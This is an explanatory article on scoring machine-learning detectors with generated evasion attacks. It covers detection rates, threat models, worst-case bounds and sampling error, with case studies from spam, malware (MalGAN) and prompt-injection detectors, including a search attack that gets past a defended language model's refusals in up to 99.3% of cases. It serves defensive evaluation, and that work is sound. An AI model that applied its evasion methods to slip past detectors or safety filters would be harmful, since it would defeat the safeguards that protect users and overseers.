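# Detection rate on generated attacks as a measure of robustness

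## Detectors, evasion attacks and the numbers used to score them

A detector is a program that labels an input, such as a file, a network flow, an email or a prompt for a language model, as malicious or benign. The detectors discussed here use machine learning to derive their labelling rule from labelled examples. An evasion attack is a malicious input altered so that a trained detector labels it benign. Developers often test a detector on evasion attacks generated by another program and report the detection rate, which is the share of attacks it catches. They treat this rate as evidence of robustness, the ability to keep working when attackers try to defeat the detector. The strength of that evidence depends on where the attacks come from and whether the attacker can respond to the detector.

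### From input to label

Software first turns the input into features, a list of numbers that describe it. In a simple spam filter, each feature records whether a given word occurs in the email (1) or not (0). Describing a program takes a longer and more varied list. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset of 3.2 million files and a format that turns each file into 2,568 numbers. These cover, among other things, the file's size, the frequency of each byte value, the libraries it imports and the details of its digital signature.

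A model then combines the features into a single score. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied two kinds of filter that do this by addition:

score = constant + sum of the weights of the words present

In a naive Bayes filter, a word's weight is roughly the logarithm of the ratio between its frequency in spam and its frequency in legitimate mail. For example, using invented figures, a word found in 8% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail has a weight of about ln(0.08/0.01) = 2.1, and a word found in 1% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail has a weight of about ln(0.01/0.05) = −1.6. A maximum entropy filter has the same form, but its training algorithm chooses all the weights together to predict the labels as well as possible. Neural networks and decision trees combine features in more complicated ways but also produce a score.

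The detector flags every input whose score is above the threshold. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from a machine-learning course, gives the example of two emails with scores of 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the email that scored 0.99. Many detectors have a default threshold of 0.5, but an operator can also derive one from benign data. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of detectors for prompt injection (text that tries to slip instructions to a language model), sets the threshold at the value that 99% of benign inputs score below and keeps it fixed in all later tests.

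### Four outcomes and three rates

Each input is either malicious or benign, and the detector either flags it or lets it pass, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented.

| | Malicious inputs | Benign inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 920 (caught attacks) | 100 (false alarms) |
| Not flagged | 80 (missed attacks) | 9,900 (correct passes) |
| Total | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The detection rate, also called the true positive rate or recall, is the share of malicious inputs that the detector flags, here 920/1,000 = 92%. The miss rate is the share it misses, here 80/1,000 = 8%. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it wrongly flags, here 100/10,000 = 1%.

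The detection rate is calculated only from malicious inputs, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. Reporting the false positive rate as well would reveal this, because it would also be 100%. Raising the threshold for flagging an input lowers both rates. In daily use, where attacks are rare, even a 1% false positive rate can mean that most flags are false alarms.

False alarms directly disrupt legitimate work when a detector acts on its own. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) examined detectors that screen text on its way to an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools. Such a system usually drops flagged text or halts the task. One detector, PIGuard, gave the harmless confirmation "Password updated." a score of 1.00, so the agent would have failed a task that involved nothing malicious.

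Both rates also depend on the test set. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) reports that the detector released with EMBER2024 catches 94.48% of the malicious files in its ordinary test set at a false positive rate of 1%. The detector performs substantially worse on a separate "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that initially evaded all of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal, a file-scanning service.

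### How evasion works, and why it upsets ordinary testing

Suppose a spam filter scores a message by adding the weights of its words to a constant of −1.0, and blocks the message if the score is above a threshold of 0. An advertisement contains the words "pills" (weight 2.1), "cheap" (1.2) and "order" (0.4). Its score is 2.7, so the filter blocks it. The spammer then adds a line containing "meeting" (−1.6), "attached" (−0.9) and "Thursday" (−0.7). The score falls to −0.5, so the message reaches the inbox with the advertisement unchanged.

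Lowd and Meek measured how well adding words to spam gets it past filters trained on half a million messages labelled by Hotmail users. They set the filters' thresholds for a false positive rate of 10%, which they said was high partly because of labelling errors, and counted how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. A spammer with no access to the filter, guessing words from public collections of text, needed 112 against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. A spammer who could send test messages and see how the filter labelled them needed only 29 and 9, though finding those words took more than 60,000 test messages for each filter. The maximum entropy filter did better on unaltered mail, missing 31% fewer spam messages at the same false positive rate, so anyone choosing on that basis would have picked the filter that was easier to evade for a spammer with test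 access.

The ordinary test sets aside part of the collected data, trains the detector on the rest and counts errors on the part set aside. The result applies to future inputs only if they resemble the collected data. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, call this the stationarity assumption and point out that an adaptive adversary breaks it. Data also change without an adversary, and some learning methods allow for such drift. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, explained that these methods are not enough because they let the data change over time, but not as a function of the classifier itself. The spammer in the example chose "meeting" because of its weight in this filter, and would have sent different spam to a filter with different weights.

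Biggio and colleagues describe the inputs under attack as a mixture of unaltered and altered samples. If *a* is the share of malicious inputs that attackers alter, then

overall detection rate = (1 − *a*) × rate on unaltered attacks + *a* × rate on altered attacks

A detector that catches 92% of unaltered attacks and 20% of altered ones has an overall detection rate of 84.8% when attackers alter a tenth of their samples, and 56% when they alter half. Researchers cannot determine the share of attacks that are altered, *a*, or the detection rate on those attacks from data collected before deployment, because both depend on what attackers do once the detector is in use. To estimate the detection rate on altered attacks in advance, researchers have to generate some themselves.

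### Generators

A generator is any procedure that turns seeds, the original malicious samples, into evasion attempts. Košťál and Jureček describe the usual sequence for malware, in which the generator takes a malicious file, changes it in ways meant to preserve its behavior, and checks whether the result gets past a detector. The main kinds of generator differ in how they choose the changes.

- Hand-written transformations apply fixed rules, such as renaming a section of a program file or appending bytes to its end, sometimes in random order.
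- Gradient-based methods calculate how the score responds to small changes in the input and make the changes that lower it most.
- Search methods try many changes and build on those that work, either by recombining and mutating the best attempts (genetic algorithms) or by rewarding a program for choices that lead to evasion (reinforcement learning).
- Generative adversarial networks train two neural networks against each other, one producing altered samples and the other judging them, often as a stand-in for the real detector.
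- Language models rewrite program code or text on instruction, for example by producing a different implementation of the same function.

These families overlap. Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, count reinforcement learning as a separate family, but Pesidious, a generator that Košťál and Jureček tested, combines it with a generative adversarial network. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, draws a more consequential distinction between methods that aim to evade a detector and methods that only produce variants, and puts several language-model systems in the second group. Those systems may produce files that look new without favouring files that a given detector would miss.

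A generator trained to evade one detector may do poorly against another. Košťál and Jureček report that in tests by its developers, AMG, a generator that uses reinforcement learning, achieved an evasion rate of 53.84% against a detector trained on an earlier EMBER dataset. The same agent's rate was 11.41% against MalConv, another malware detector, and averaged 2.31% against commercial antivirus products. The low rate against MalConv is weak evidence that MalConv resists evasion, because AMG had learned its changes against a different detector.

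### Threat models

A test with generated attacks therefore needs a threat model, which is a description of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Biggio and colleagues describe all three in detail. In an evasion attack, the goal is to get malicious inputs labelled benign, either as many as possible or a few chosen ones. Attackers may also have other aims, such as causing so many false alarms that the detector becomes useless. Knowledge covers the training data, features, learning algorithm, trained weights and any feedback the detector gives. Capability covers what the attacker may change and by how much. For example, a spammer might be able to alter up to 20 words per message, while a malware author can make only changes that keep the program working.

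In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the detector, including its trained weights. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its report on attacks against machine learning, says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the detector's internals but may be able to submit inputs and observe the results. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the features but not the weights. An attacker without inside access can train a substitute detector, build white-box attacks against it and try them on the real target.

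A test report that uses the term "black-box" should define it. Košťál and Jureček reserve it for attackers who learn only the final label, while NIST also includes those who obtain the score, which reveals much more per query. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, note that even a black-box attacker must have some idea of what kind of features the detector uses, since changes that touch none of them cannot affect the label.

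White-box tests may not reflect the attacks that detectors face in practice. NIST cites a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 evasion attempts. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation. The study covered only one product and only uncertain samples, so it would have missed attacks that the detector confidently labelled benign. A white-box test gives the worst case only for the kinds of change it permits, and the study suggests that a realistic threat model may include crude changes that a mathematically stronger attack leaves out.

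### Reactive and proactive arms races

Defenders can wait for attacks and then patch the detector, which Biggio and colleagues call the reactive arms race. The attacker studies the detector to find a way past it, and the designer then studies the new attacks and retrains the detector or adds features that expose them. Biggio and Roli illustrate the cycle with spam. Filters learned to recognise suspicious words, so spammers misspelled them or added innocuous ones. In 2005 spammers began to put the message inside an image, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with signatures of known images and software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then covered the images with random noise. Defenders next trained detectors on visual features, and the volume of image spam later declined.

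Patching can work well against an attack that has already appeared. In Lowd and Meek's experiments, adding words to spam cut the amount that the original filters blocked by between 63% and almost 100%. After retraining on altered messages, the filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack, whether or not it contained added words. Lowd and Meek found only frequent retraining effective, and they expected it to help only if operators could retrain faster than spammers found new words.

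In the proactive arms race, the designer writes down a threat model before deployment, simulates the attacks it allows, measures the damage, adds countermeasures where necessary and repeats the process. Biggio and colleagues expect this to slow the reactive race, because attackers must spend more time and skill to find a weakness. It cannot end the race, since the designer simulates only the attacks that someone thought of.

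Generators produce the simulated attacks, which can be used both to train a detector and to test it. Rullo observes that existing evaluations of such training have used the same attack strategies for training and testing, so it remains unclear whether the resulting detectors would catch a different kind of attack.

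## Computing the detection rate on generated attacks, and what it is good for

### The procedure

After choosing a threat model and a generator, an evaluator can measure the detection rate in five steps. The order matters because decisions made after seeing the results can inflate the measured rate.

1. Choose the seeds. They should resemble the malicious inputs that the detector will meet in use. Record the family or campaign that each one comes from, and run the detector on the unaltered seeds, since it may already miss some.
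2. Fix the threshold on benign inputs that played no part in training. Detectors tend to give unusually low scores to benign inputs from their own training data. A threshold based on those scores would be too low, which would raise the detection rate in the test but cause more false alarms than expected in use.
3. Run the generator on every seed. Record its version, its settings, the number of attempts it makes per seed and any feedback it receives from the detector.
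4. Check that the outputs still work as attacks and stay within the threat model, and set aside those that fail.
5. Run the detector on the remaining outputs and count how many it flags, keeping the results for each seed.

### The formula

Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the detector flags input *x* and 0 if it does not. Let *G*(*s*, *r*) be the version that the generator makes from seed *s* when its random choices come out as *r*. For *n* seeds,

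detection rate = (1/*n*) × sum over all seeds *s* of [average of *f*(*G*(*s*, *r*)) over *r*]

The average in square brackets is the probability that the detector flags a version of that seed. An evaluator can estimate it by running the generator several times on the seed and taking the share of versions that the detector flags.

The formula gives every seed the same weight, which matters when some seeds yield more versions than others. Rullo notes that an attack may produce several successful variants of one malware sample and none of another. Suppose a generator makes nine versions of one program and one version of another, and the detector flags all nine but misses the one. Pooling the ten files gives a detection rate of 90%, while averaging by seed gives 50%.

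The detection rate is the average probability that one detector, at one threshold, flags what one generator makes from a given set of seeds. A different generator can give a very different rate. In *IDSGAN*, Lin, Shi and Xue (2018) used a generative adversarial network to alter records of network traffic. One of their detectors, which labels a record by comparing it with the most similar training examples, caught 77.22% of unaltered denial-of-service attacks. It caught 0.92% of the altered attacks when the generator could change every feature that the attack did not depend on, and 70.97% when the generator could change only some of those features.

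### Why the measured rate is an upper bound

The worst-case detection rate is the share of seeds that the detector flags in every version the threat model allows. If *V*(*s*) is the set of allowed versions of seed *s*, then

worst-case detection rate = (1/*n*) × sum over all seeds *s* of [smallest value of *f*(*v*) for any *v* in *V*(*s*)]

The smallest value is 1 if the detector flags every allowed version and 0 if even one gets through. A generator that stays within the threat model produces only versions in *V*(*s*). For each of those versions, *f* is at least as large as the smallest value over the whole set, so the average of *f* over the generator's output is too. This holds for every seed, and therefore also for the average over seeds:

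worst-case detection rate ≤ detection rate measured with any generator that stays within the threat model

For example, suppose a seed program has 1,000 allowed versions and the detector flags 999 of them. A generator that picks versions at random gives a detection rate of 99.9% for this seed. The seed adds nothing to the worst-case rate, because an attacker who finds the remaining version evades the detector.

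A low measured rate therefore proves that the detector is weak. If it catches 30% of valid attacks, its worst-case rate on those seeds is at most 30%, and the evaluator has the missed files as evidence. A measured rate of 98%, however, is compatible with any worst-case rate from 0% to 98%. A low rate proves weakness only if the generated attacks fit the threat model, since it could otherwise come from changes that no attacker could make.

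Evaluators usually cannot calculate the worst case directly. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that checking every permitted change to an image classifier's input is generally computationally intractable. Researchers instead run an attack and treat the result as an upper bound on robustness. Stronger attacks bring this bound closer to the true value but require more computation. For malware, Rullo shows that no fixed number of attempts guarantees that a search will find an evading version for every sample and detector. Some samples may have no such version, and for others the search may take arbitrarily long.

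In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) show how much the bound can change with the length of the search alone. They attacked a defended language model with 50 harmful requests. The attack succeeded 88.0% of the time after 100 search steps and 99.3% with up to 500, which lowered the upper bound on robustness from 12.0% to 0.7%. Against defences that randomly alter the input, measured robustness stayed between 62% and 88%. Chen and colleagues consider those bounds loose, because randomness can hinder the search even when successful attacks exist.

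A high detection rate can still be evidence of robustness if the generator would probably have exposed a weak detector. To check this, *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes modifying the defence so that it is certain to be vulnerable, then running the original attack on it. If that attack also fails on the modified defence, its failure against the real one is little evidence of robustness.

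Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, offers a way to quantify the evidence from a failed attack. Suppose an attack procedure has a 90% chance of succeeding against a weak system and a 10% chance against a strong one. If it fails, the odds that the system is weak fall by a factor of nine, since (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 9. If the chance of success against a strong system were 85% instead, the odds would fall by a factor of only 1.5. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often the attack succeeds against each kind of system.

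### Combining several generators

Suppose three generators each make one version of each of the same 100 seeds, and a detector misses ten versions from each generator, for a detection rate of 90% in all three tests. The detector catches 90 seeds in all three tests if it misses the same ten each time, but only 70 if it never misses the same seed twice. Partial overlap gives a number in between. If the misses were independent, the expected number would be about 73 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%).

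For any number of generators tested on the same seeds,

1 − sum of the miss rates ≤ share of seeds caught in every test ≤ 1 − largest miss rate

The evaluator cannot tell from the three rates where in this range the detector falls, and their average is 90% in every case. To find out, the evaluator has to keep a table with one row per seed and one column per generator, then count the rows without a miss.

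Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls this method attack bundling and recommends it over the common practice of testing several attacks and reporting the worst single result. That practice can greatly overstate robustness. If there are 100 seeds and 100 generators, and each generator gets only one seed past the detector, a different one for each generator, the worst single detection rate is 99%. Yet an attacker who could choose the right generator for each seed would succeed every time.

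The combined figure applies to attackers who can try several versions and use the one that works. Goodfellow points out that some attackers cannot do this. They may have too little time, lack access to the detector, or face a service that bans accounts for probing it. For an attacker who gets one attempt and no feedback, the rate for the most effective single generator is a better guide. The combined figure is still an upper bound on the worst-case rate, since a fourth generator might get past the detector on seeds where the first three failed.

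### Sampling error

The seeds are a sample of the malicious programs or messages that attackers might start from, so the measured rate varies by chance. This uncertainty is easy to overlook when a detector misses nothing. If its true miss rate is *p*, the probability of no misses in *n* independent samples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 1% and 300 samples, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, and it is lower for higher miss rates. If a detector misses none of the 300 samples, the evaluator can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that it misses less than about 1% of such attacks.

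The upper limit is approximately 3/*n*, a formula known as the rule of three, which Kaur credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With no failures in 520 samples, the upper limit is 0.57%. Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 samples with no failures. A system that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59.4% chance of showing no failures in 520 samples.

These limits apply only to the generator in the test and to seeds like those in the sample. More output from the same generator makes the estimated detection rate against that generator more precise, but does not bring it closer to the worst case.

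### Related samples

The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent, but 300 variants of 10 programs are not. The detector may catch all 30 variants of a program because it recognises code they share, or miss all 30 because it doesn't recognise the program at all.

Kaur applies a standard correction called the design effect:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the average number of samples per group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. For 300 variants of 10 programs, *m* is 30. The last column of the table uses the effective sample size in place of *n*.

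| Correlation *ρ* | Effective sample size | Approximate 95% upper limit on the miss rate after no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

Kaur describes this substitution as a rough approximation and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly. But an evaluator cannot estimate the correlation from a test with no misses, because every result is the same. Without an estimate from elsewhere, the cautious choice is to count the 10 programs and accept the 26% limit.

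Detection results on real malware also cluster by family. For each of 57 malware families, Rullo trained the detector MalConv with only five samples of that family and tested it on the family's ten most recent samples. MalConv missed 10.5% of the test samples. If the misses had been independent, about 19 families would have had no misses, but 34 had none. In each of the other 23, MalConv missed between one and nine of the ten samples. An evaluator who drew many samples from a few of these families could have obtained almost any detection rate.

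If the detector misses some attacks, evaluators can calculate a clustered standard error, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for tests of language models. This method adds up the deviations from the average within each group before squaring them, so correlated results count as less evidence. Suppose a detector catches all 30 variants of nine programs and misses all 30 variants of a tenth, for a detection rate of 90%. Treating the 300 variants as independent gives a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, while clustering them by program gives 9.5.

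*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, handles the problem by repeatedly sampling whole groups at random instead of individual results. Both methods wrongly give an uncertainty of zero when the detector misses nothing. Even when it misses some attacks, reliable intervals are difficult to get from small tests. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

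Evaluators also need to decide what counts as one trial. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred test inputs, choosing each based on the last response, has completed one trial. By the same reasoning, a generator that queries the detector a thousand times while working on one seed has completed one trial, whether or not it succeeds.

### Evasion increase rate

Some papers report how much an attack lowers the detection rate instead of the rate itself. Lin and colleagues use the evasion increase rate:

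evasion increase rate = 1 − (detection rate on altered attacks / detection rate on original attacks)

One detector, a support vector machine, detected 82.37% of the original denial-of-service records and 0.04% of the altered ones. The evasion increase rate was therefore 1 − 0.04/82.37 = 99.95%.

The ratio is hard to interpret when the original detection rate is low. In another group of attacks, in which intruders try to gain access to a machine or extra privileges on it, the same type of detector caught only 0.68% of the original records and none of the altered ones. The evasion increase rate was therefore 100%, slightly higher than in the first case, although the generator had reduced detection by only 0.68 percentage points. Readers need both detection rates to tell these situations apart.

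### The share of antivirus engines that flag a file

"Detection rate" has another meaning in some research that uses VirusTotal. In *MalFox*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2020) define it as the share of the service's antivirus engines that flag a single file. They submitted 1,000 malicious files and an altered version of each to 82 engines. On average, 68.8% of engines flagged an original file and 29.7% flagged its altered version, a drop of 39.1 percentage points. The paper reports this as a relative decrease of 56.8%.

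The two meanings can be shown in a table with a row for each file and a column for each engine. The usual detection rate comes from one column and is the share of files that one engine catches, while the rate in *MalFox* comes from one row and is the share of engines that catch one file. Someone choosing an antivirus product needs to know how well each engine does, but an average of 29.7% could mean that each engine catches about 30% of the altered files, or that 24 engines catch nearly all of them and the other 58 catch almost none.

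Zhong and colleagues justify their measure by noting that most users install only one or two antivirus products, so a file that fewer engines flag is more likely to get through. But an organisation that can consult all 82 engines could have caught all 1,000 altered files by blocking any file that at least one engine flagged, because even the most evasive triggered 15 engines (18.3%). This rule might also block many harmless files.

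*MalFox* reports two other measures that also need careful reading. Its "evasive rate" of 56.2% is the relative drop in the number of engines that flag a file, averaged across files. Its "accuracy" of 99.0% is the share of altered files that get past a neural network in the generator itself, so a higher figure means better evasion.

### The case for the metric

Despite its limits, the detection rate on generated attacks answers several practical questions well, often with less work than any alternative. Once an evaluator has a set of working attacks, measuring the rate takes only one run of the detector over the files. Making the files takes more work. Rullo notes that checking whether altered malware still works typically means running it in an isolated environment, but an evaluator can do this once and reuse the files for every later version of the detector. Attacks that search for weaknesses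 afresh must repeat their work each time. Chen and colleagues found that their 500-step attack took too much computation to run for every comparison they wanted to make, so they used 100 steps for most of them.

A stored test set also lets anyone reproduce the result exactly, provided they use the same threshold and the detector has no random element. The result is easy to understand without specialist knowledge, and a bad one calls for immediate action. If a simple generator gets half of its attacks past a detector, the developers have a problem to fix before they pay for a more demanding test.

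Repeatability is especially useful when developers update a detector. Suppose the old version catches 900 of 1,000 stored attacks and the new one catches 920. The new version may catch 60 attacks that the old one missed, but miss 40 that the old one caught. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, call such losses security regression and measure it as the share of samples that the old version labelled correctly and the new version gets wrong. In their experiments with ordinary malware, updated detectors missed up to 3–6% of the samples they had caught before, sometimes even though their average performance had improved. These losses matter because attackers can reuse old malware or modify it slightly. Developers can find them by comparing the two versions' results on each stored attack, but may overlook them if they compare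 only the overall rates.

Robustness to newly generated attacks can also regress. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) compared seven image classifiers already trained to resist altered images. Replacing one with a more robust one still made roughly 2% to 6% of test images newly vulnerable. In one case, the share of images on which the attack succeeded fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, while 6.30% of images became newly vulnerable. The researchers ran the attack afresh against each classifier, which can reveal weaknesses that a stored set of attacks would miss. A stored set takes less computation and shows directly whether old attacks have started to work again.

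The metric also measures protection against known attack tools. Many attackers may download a published generator and run it without adapting it to the target. The detection rate on that generator's output estimates how often the detector will catch their attacks, provided that the test uses seeds and settings similar to theirs. A developer can keep a collection of such tools and test every release against it, much as software companies rerun tests for bugs they have already fixed.

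Developers can also train on the attacks that a detector misses, since these are labelled examples of its mistakes. This can work very well against the same generator. *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (2017) describes a detector that caught all the generated samples after retraining, until the researchers retrained the generator too. Rullo is more doubtful about generated malware as a general source of training data, because a generator may produce few successful variants, or very similar ones, when it has few seeds. Developers who train on generated attacks should divide the data by seed, so that all variants of a program go either into training or into testing. Otherwise the detector can score well by recognising programs it has already seen.

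## What a high rate means when the generator does not respond to the defence

A generator is fixed if nobody retrains or redesigns it once the defence under test exists. A detector can catch everything a fixed generator produces and still miss nearly everything from an updated version of it. A well-known 2017 experiment with a generator called MalGAN demonstrated this.

### The MalGAN experiment

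In *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, Hu and Tan collected about 180,000 programs, about 30% of them malicious. They described each program by 160 binary features, each recording whether the program calls a particular operating system function. The attacker in their threat model knows which features the detector uses and can see how it labels any program, but does not know the detector's learning algorithm or weights.

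MalGAN consists of two neural networks. The generator takes a malicious program's features and ten random numbers, and chooses features to add. It never removes a feature, because that could break the malware. The random numbers let it make different versions of one program. The second network is a substitute that imitates the real detector. The generator learns from gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect a detector's score. The real detector returns only labels, so the attacker needs the substitute to provide gradients.

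Training repeats four steps:

1. The generator alters a batch of malicious programs.
2. The real detector labels the altered programs and a batch of benign ones.
3. The substitute learns to give the same labels as the real detector, even where they are wrong.
4. The generator adjusts its weights to lower the substitute's scores for the altered programs.

Hu and Tan used MalGAN to attack six types of detector. When MalGAN and the detector had the same training data, a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote on the label) caught 95.38% of the original malware in the test set and 0.19% of the altered versions. A single decision tree caught 0.16% of the altered versions, and the other four detectors caught none. Giving MalGAN and the detector separate training data made little difference. The random forest then caught 0.80% of the altered versions, and the decision tree caught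 2.11%.

Hu and Tan then retrained the random forest on MalGAN's output, and it detected 100% of the altered samples, including those in the test set. An evaluation that ended here would have recorded perfect detection. But when they retrained MalGAN against the updated detector, the detection rate fell to 0% within one epoch (one pass through the training data). They alternated the two kinds of retraining ten times, and each time the rate rose to 100% and fell back to 0%.

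### The same type of detector against other generators

Hu and Tan also attacked a random forest with a gradient-based method that other researchers had designed for neural networks. The method adds one feature at a time, choosing the one that most favours a benign label, until the label changes or no features remain. A random forest has no gradients, so they calculated them on a substitute neural network. The random forest still caught 90.96% of the altered test samples, compared with 0.19% of MalGAN's.

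The gradient-based attack failed because its substitute had learned from ordinary programs and was inaccurate on altered ones, which no longer resembled them after several additions. Hu and Tan tried retraining the substitute on altered programs from the training set. This lowered the detection rate to 46.18% on the training set, but only to 90.12% on the test set. A developer who had run only the gradient-based attack would have seen detection fall by about four percentage points and might have concluded that the random forest was robust.

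MalGAN is not always the stronger attack, so an evaluator cannot choose one generator as the strongest test for every detector. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (Podschwadt and Takabi, 2019) compared twelve attacks on neural networks that detect Android malware. On a network with 500 input features, a gradient-based attack evaded detection 33% of the time after changing about two features per app. MalGAN changed 227 features on average and never evaded detection. Podschwadt and Takabi describe training MalGAN against a smaller network than the one under attack, which may partly explain why it failed. On a second, much smaller dataset, MalGAN evaded detection 77.1% of the time and the gradient-based attack 100% of the time.

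### Updating three generators

Hoang, Pham and Bui (2025), in *Mal-D2GAN*, repeated the retraining cycle with MalGAN, a variant called Mal-LSGAN and their own generator, Mal-D2GAN, which uses a second detector network during training. They retrained five types of detector on each generator's output, and in all fifteen cases the retrained detector caught 100% of that generator's samples. They then updated each generator against the retrained detectors and measured the detection rate again.

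| Detector | After updating Mal-D2GAN | After updating Mal-LSGAN | After updating MalGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.29% | 100% | 16.96% |
| Decision tree | 0.88% | 20.07% | 36.90% |
| AdaBoost | 0.00% | 14.37% | 20.72% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.00% | 100% | 43.61% |
| Nearest neighbours | 14.66% | 11.14% | 87.29% |

The fifteen identical scores before the update did not show these differences. The two scores of 100% after the update do not prove that those detectors are robust, because Mal-LSGAN may have failed to learn a new attack. Training a generative adversarial network is often unstable, and the researchers allowed only five epochs for retraining. Hoang and colleagues do not report how Mal-D2GAN performs against the random forest that withstood Mal-LSGAN.

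These results are not a replication of the 2017 experiment. Hoang and colleagues used 20,000 programs, 70% of them malicious, and obtained the features by running them in an isolated environment. They trained the generators for 20 epochs, while Hu and Tan allowed up to 100. Before retraining, Hoang and colleagues' random forest caught 31.80% of MalGAN's test samples, compared with 0.19% in the original paper.

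### What the detector learns

A training algorithm uses whatever features separate the malicious examples from the benign ones, and in generated samples these may be regularities that the generator introduced. Suppose a generator adds the same five harmless function calls to every malicious program, and benign programs almost never make all five. A detector can then catch every generated sample by looking for those five calls together, without using any feature related to what the malware does.

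The test will not reveal the problem, because the test samples come from the same generator and contain the same five calls. Splitting the data by seed does not help either, because the five calls appear in every altered program. If an attacker changes the generator to add five different calls, the detector's rule stops working.

Hu and Tan explain their results similarly. The generator's weights determine how often each pattern occurs in its samples, so an attacker can retrain the generator to produce samples unlike those the detector learned from. This explanation fits the repeated swings between 100% and 0%, although Hu and Tan did not examine which features the retrained random forest relied on.

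Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*. They trained a model to distinguish original programs from altered ones and concluded that substantial changes can reveal the technique that produced them. If a detector relies on such traces, its detection rate is weak evidence of how well it would work against attackers who use another tool or modify this one.

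### Three relationships between generator and detector

To interpret a high detection rate, an evaluator needs to know whether the detector learned from the generator's output and which detector, if any, the generator learned to evade. The table describes three common cases.

| Generator | What a high detection rate supports |
|---|---|
| Fixed before the defence, and not used in training it | The detector catches this generator's attacks without having learned from them |
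| Used to train the defence | The detector has learned to recognise this generator's output |
| Aimed at another model | Attacks that exploit the other model's weaknesses rarely work on this detector |

In all three cases, the detection rate is only an upper bound on the worst-case rate, and it does not measure how the detector performs when the attacker responds to it.

One benchmark can involve more than one of these cases. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of prompt-injection detectors, draws its attacks from a fixed mixture of six strategies and states that the attacker receives no feedback and does not adapt. Three of the detectors were trained on the benchmark's own training data, while the others run as released. A high score from a detector run as released is therefore better evidence that it can handle unfamiliar attacks than the same score from one of those three, provided its developers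 had not trained it on similar attacks.

Rullo's criticism of tests that reuse the training attacks applies to EXE-scanner, a malware detector trained only on altered malware and designed to run alongside an existing detector.

### Samples built for another detector

Salman and colleagues altered Windows programs to evade one of three detectors, then ran all three on the altered programs. MalConv is a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. EMBER-RF is a random forest that uses statistics about a file's contents. The third detector uses ssdeep, which computes a short fingerprint of a file and compares it with the fingerprints of known files. The attack replaces or moves instructions in ways meant to preserve the program's behaviour. Each cell shows the detection rate on malware before and after the attack.

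| Target of the attack | MalConv | EMBER-RF | ssdeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 80.1% → 38.2% | 77.1% → 73.8% | 100% → 97.1% |
| EMBER-RF | 84.3% → 84.3% | 60.1% → 46.3% | 100% → 95.8% |
| ssdeep | 80.7% → 81.0% | 84.8% → 74.8% | 100% → 16.5% |

In each row, the targeted detector's rate drops the most. Testing ssdeep only on samples built for MalConv would have given a detection rate of 97.1%, although an attack aimed at ssdeep reduced it to 16.5%. The rows cover different sets of malware, because the attack software successfully processed only 34% to 82% of the 3,362 malicious files, depending on the target.

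The high rates for ssdeep can also be explained more simply by its database, which Salman and colleagues filled with the fingerprints of the original test files. ssdeep only had to match altered copies to those originals, an advantage it would not have against a new malicious program.

Salman and colleagues suggest combining detectors, since an attack built for one often fails against the others. When they flagged a file only if at least two of the three detectors did, they caught 94.4% of the original malware and 76.4% of the versions built to evade MalConv, compared with 39.8% of those versions for MalConv alone. However, altering benign files to make MalConv flag them raised the combined system's false positive rate from 1.0% to 63.4%. These figures do not cover attacks that target the combined system itself.

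In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured how much more effective an attack becomes when it can respond to the detector. They used reinforcement learning against a substitute detector to train a policy that chooses each change to a malicious Android app. When they sent the real detector samples that had already evaded the substitute, the attack succeeded 43.3% of the time. When the policy could keep changing each app and see the real detector's label up to 20 times, it succeeded 78.8% of the time.

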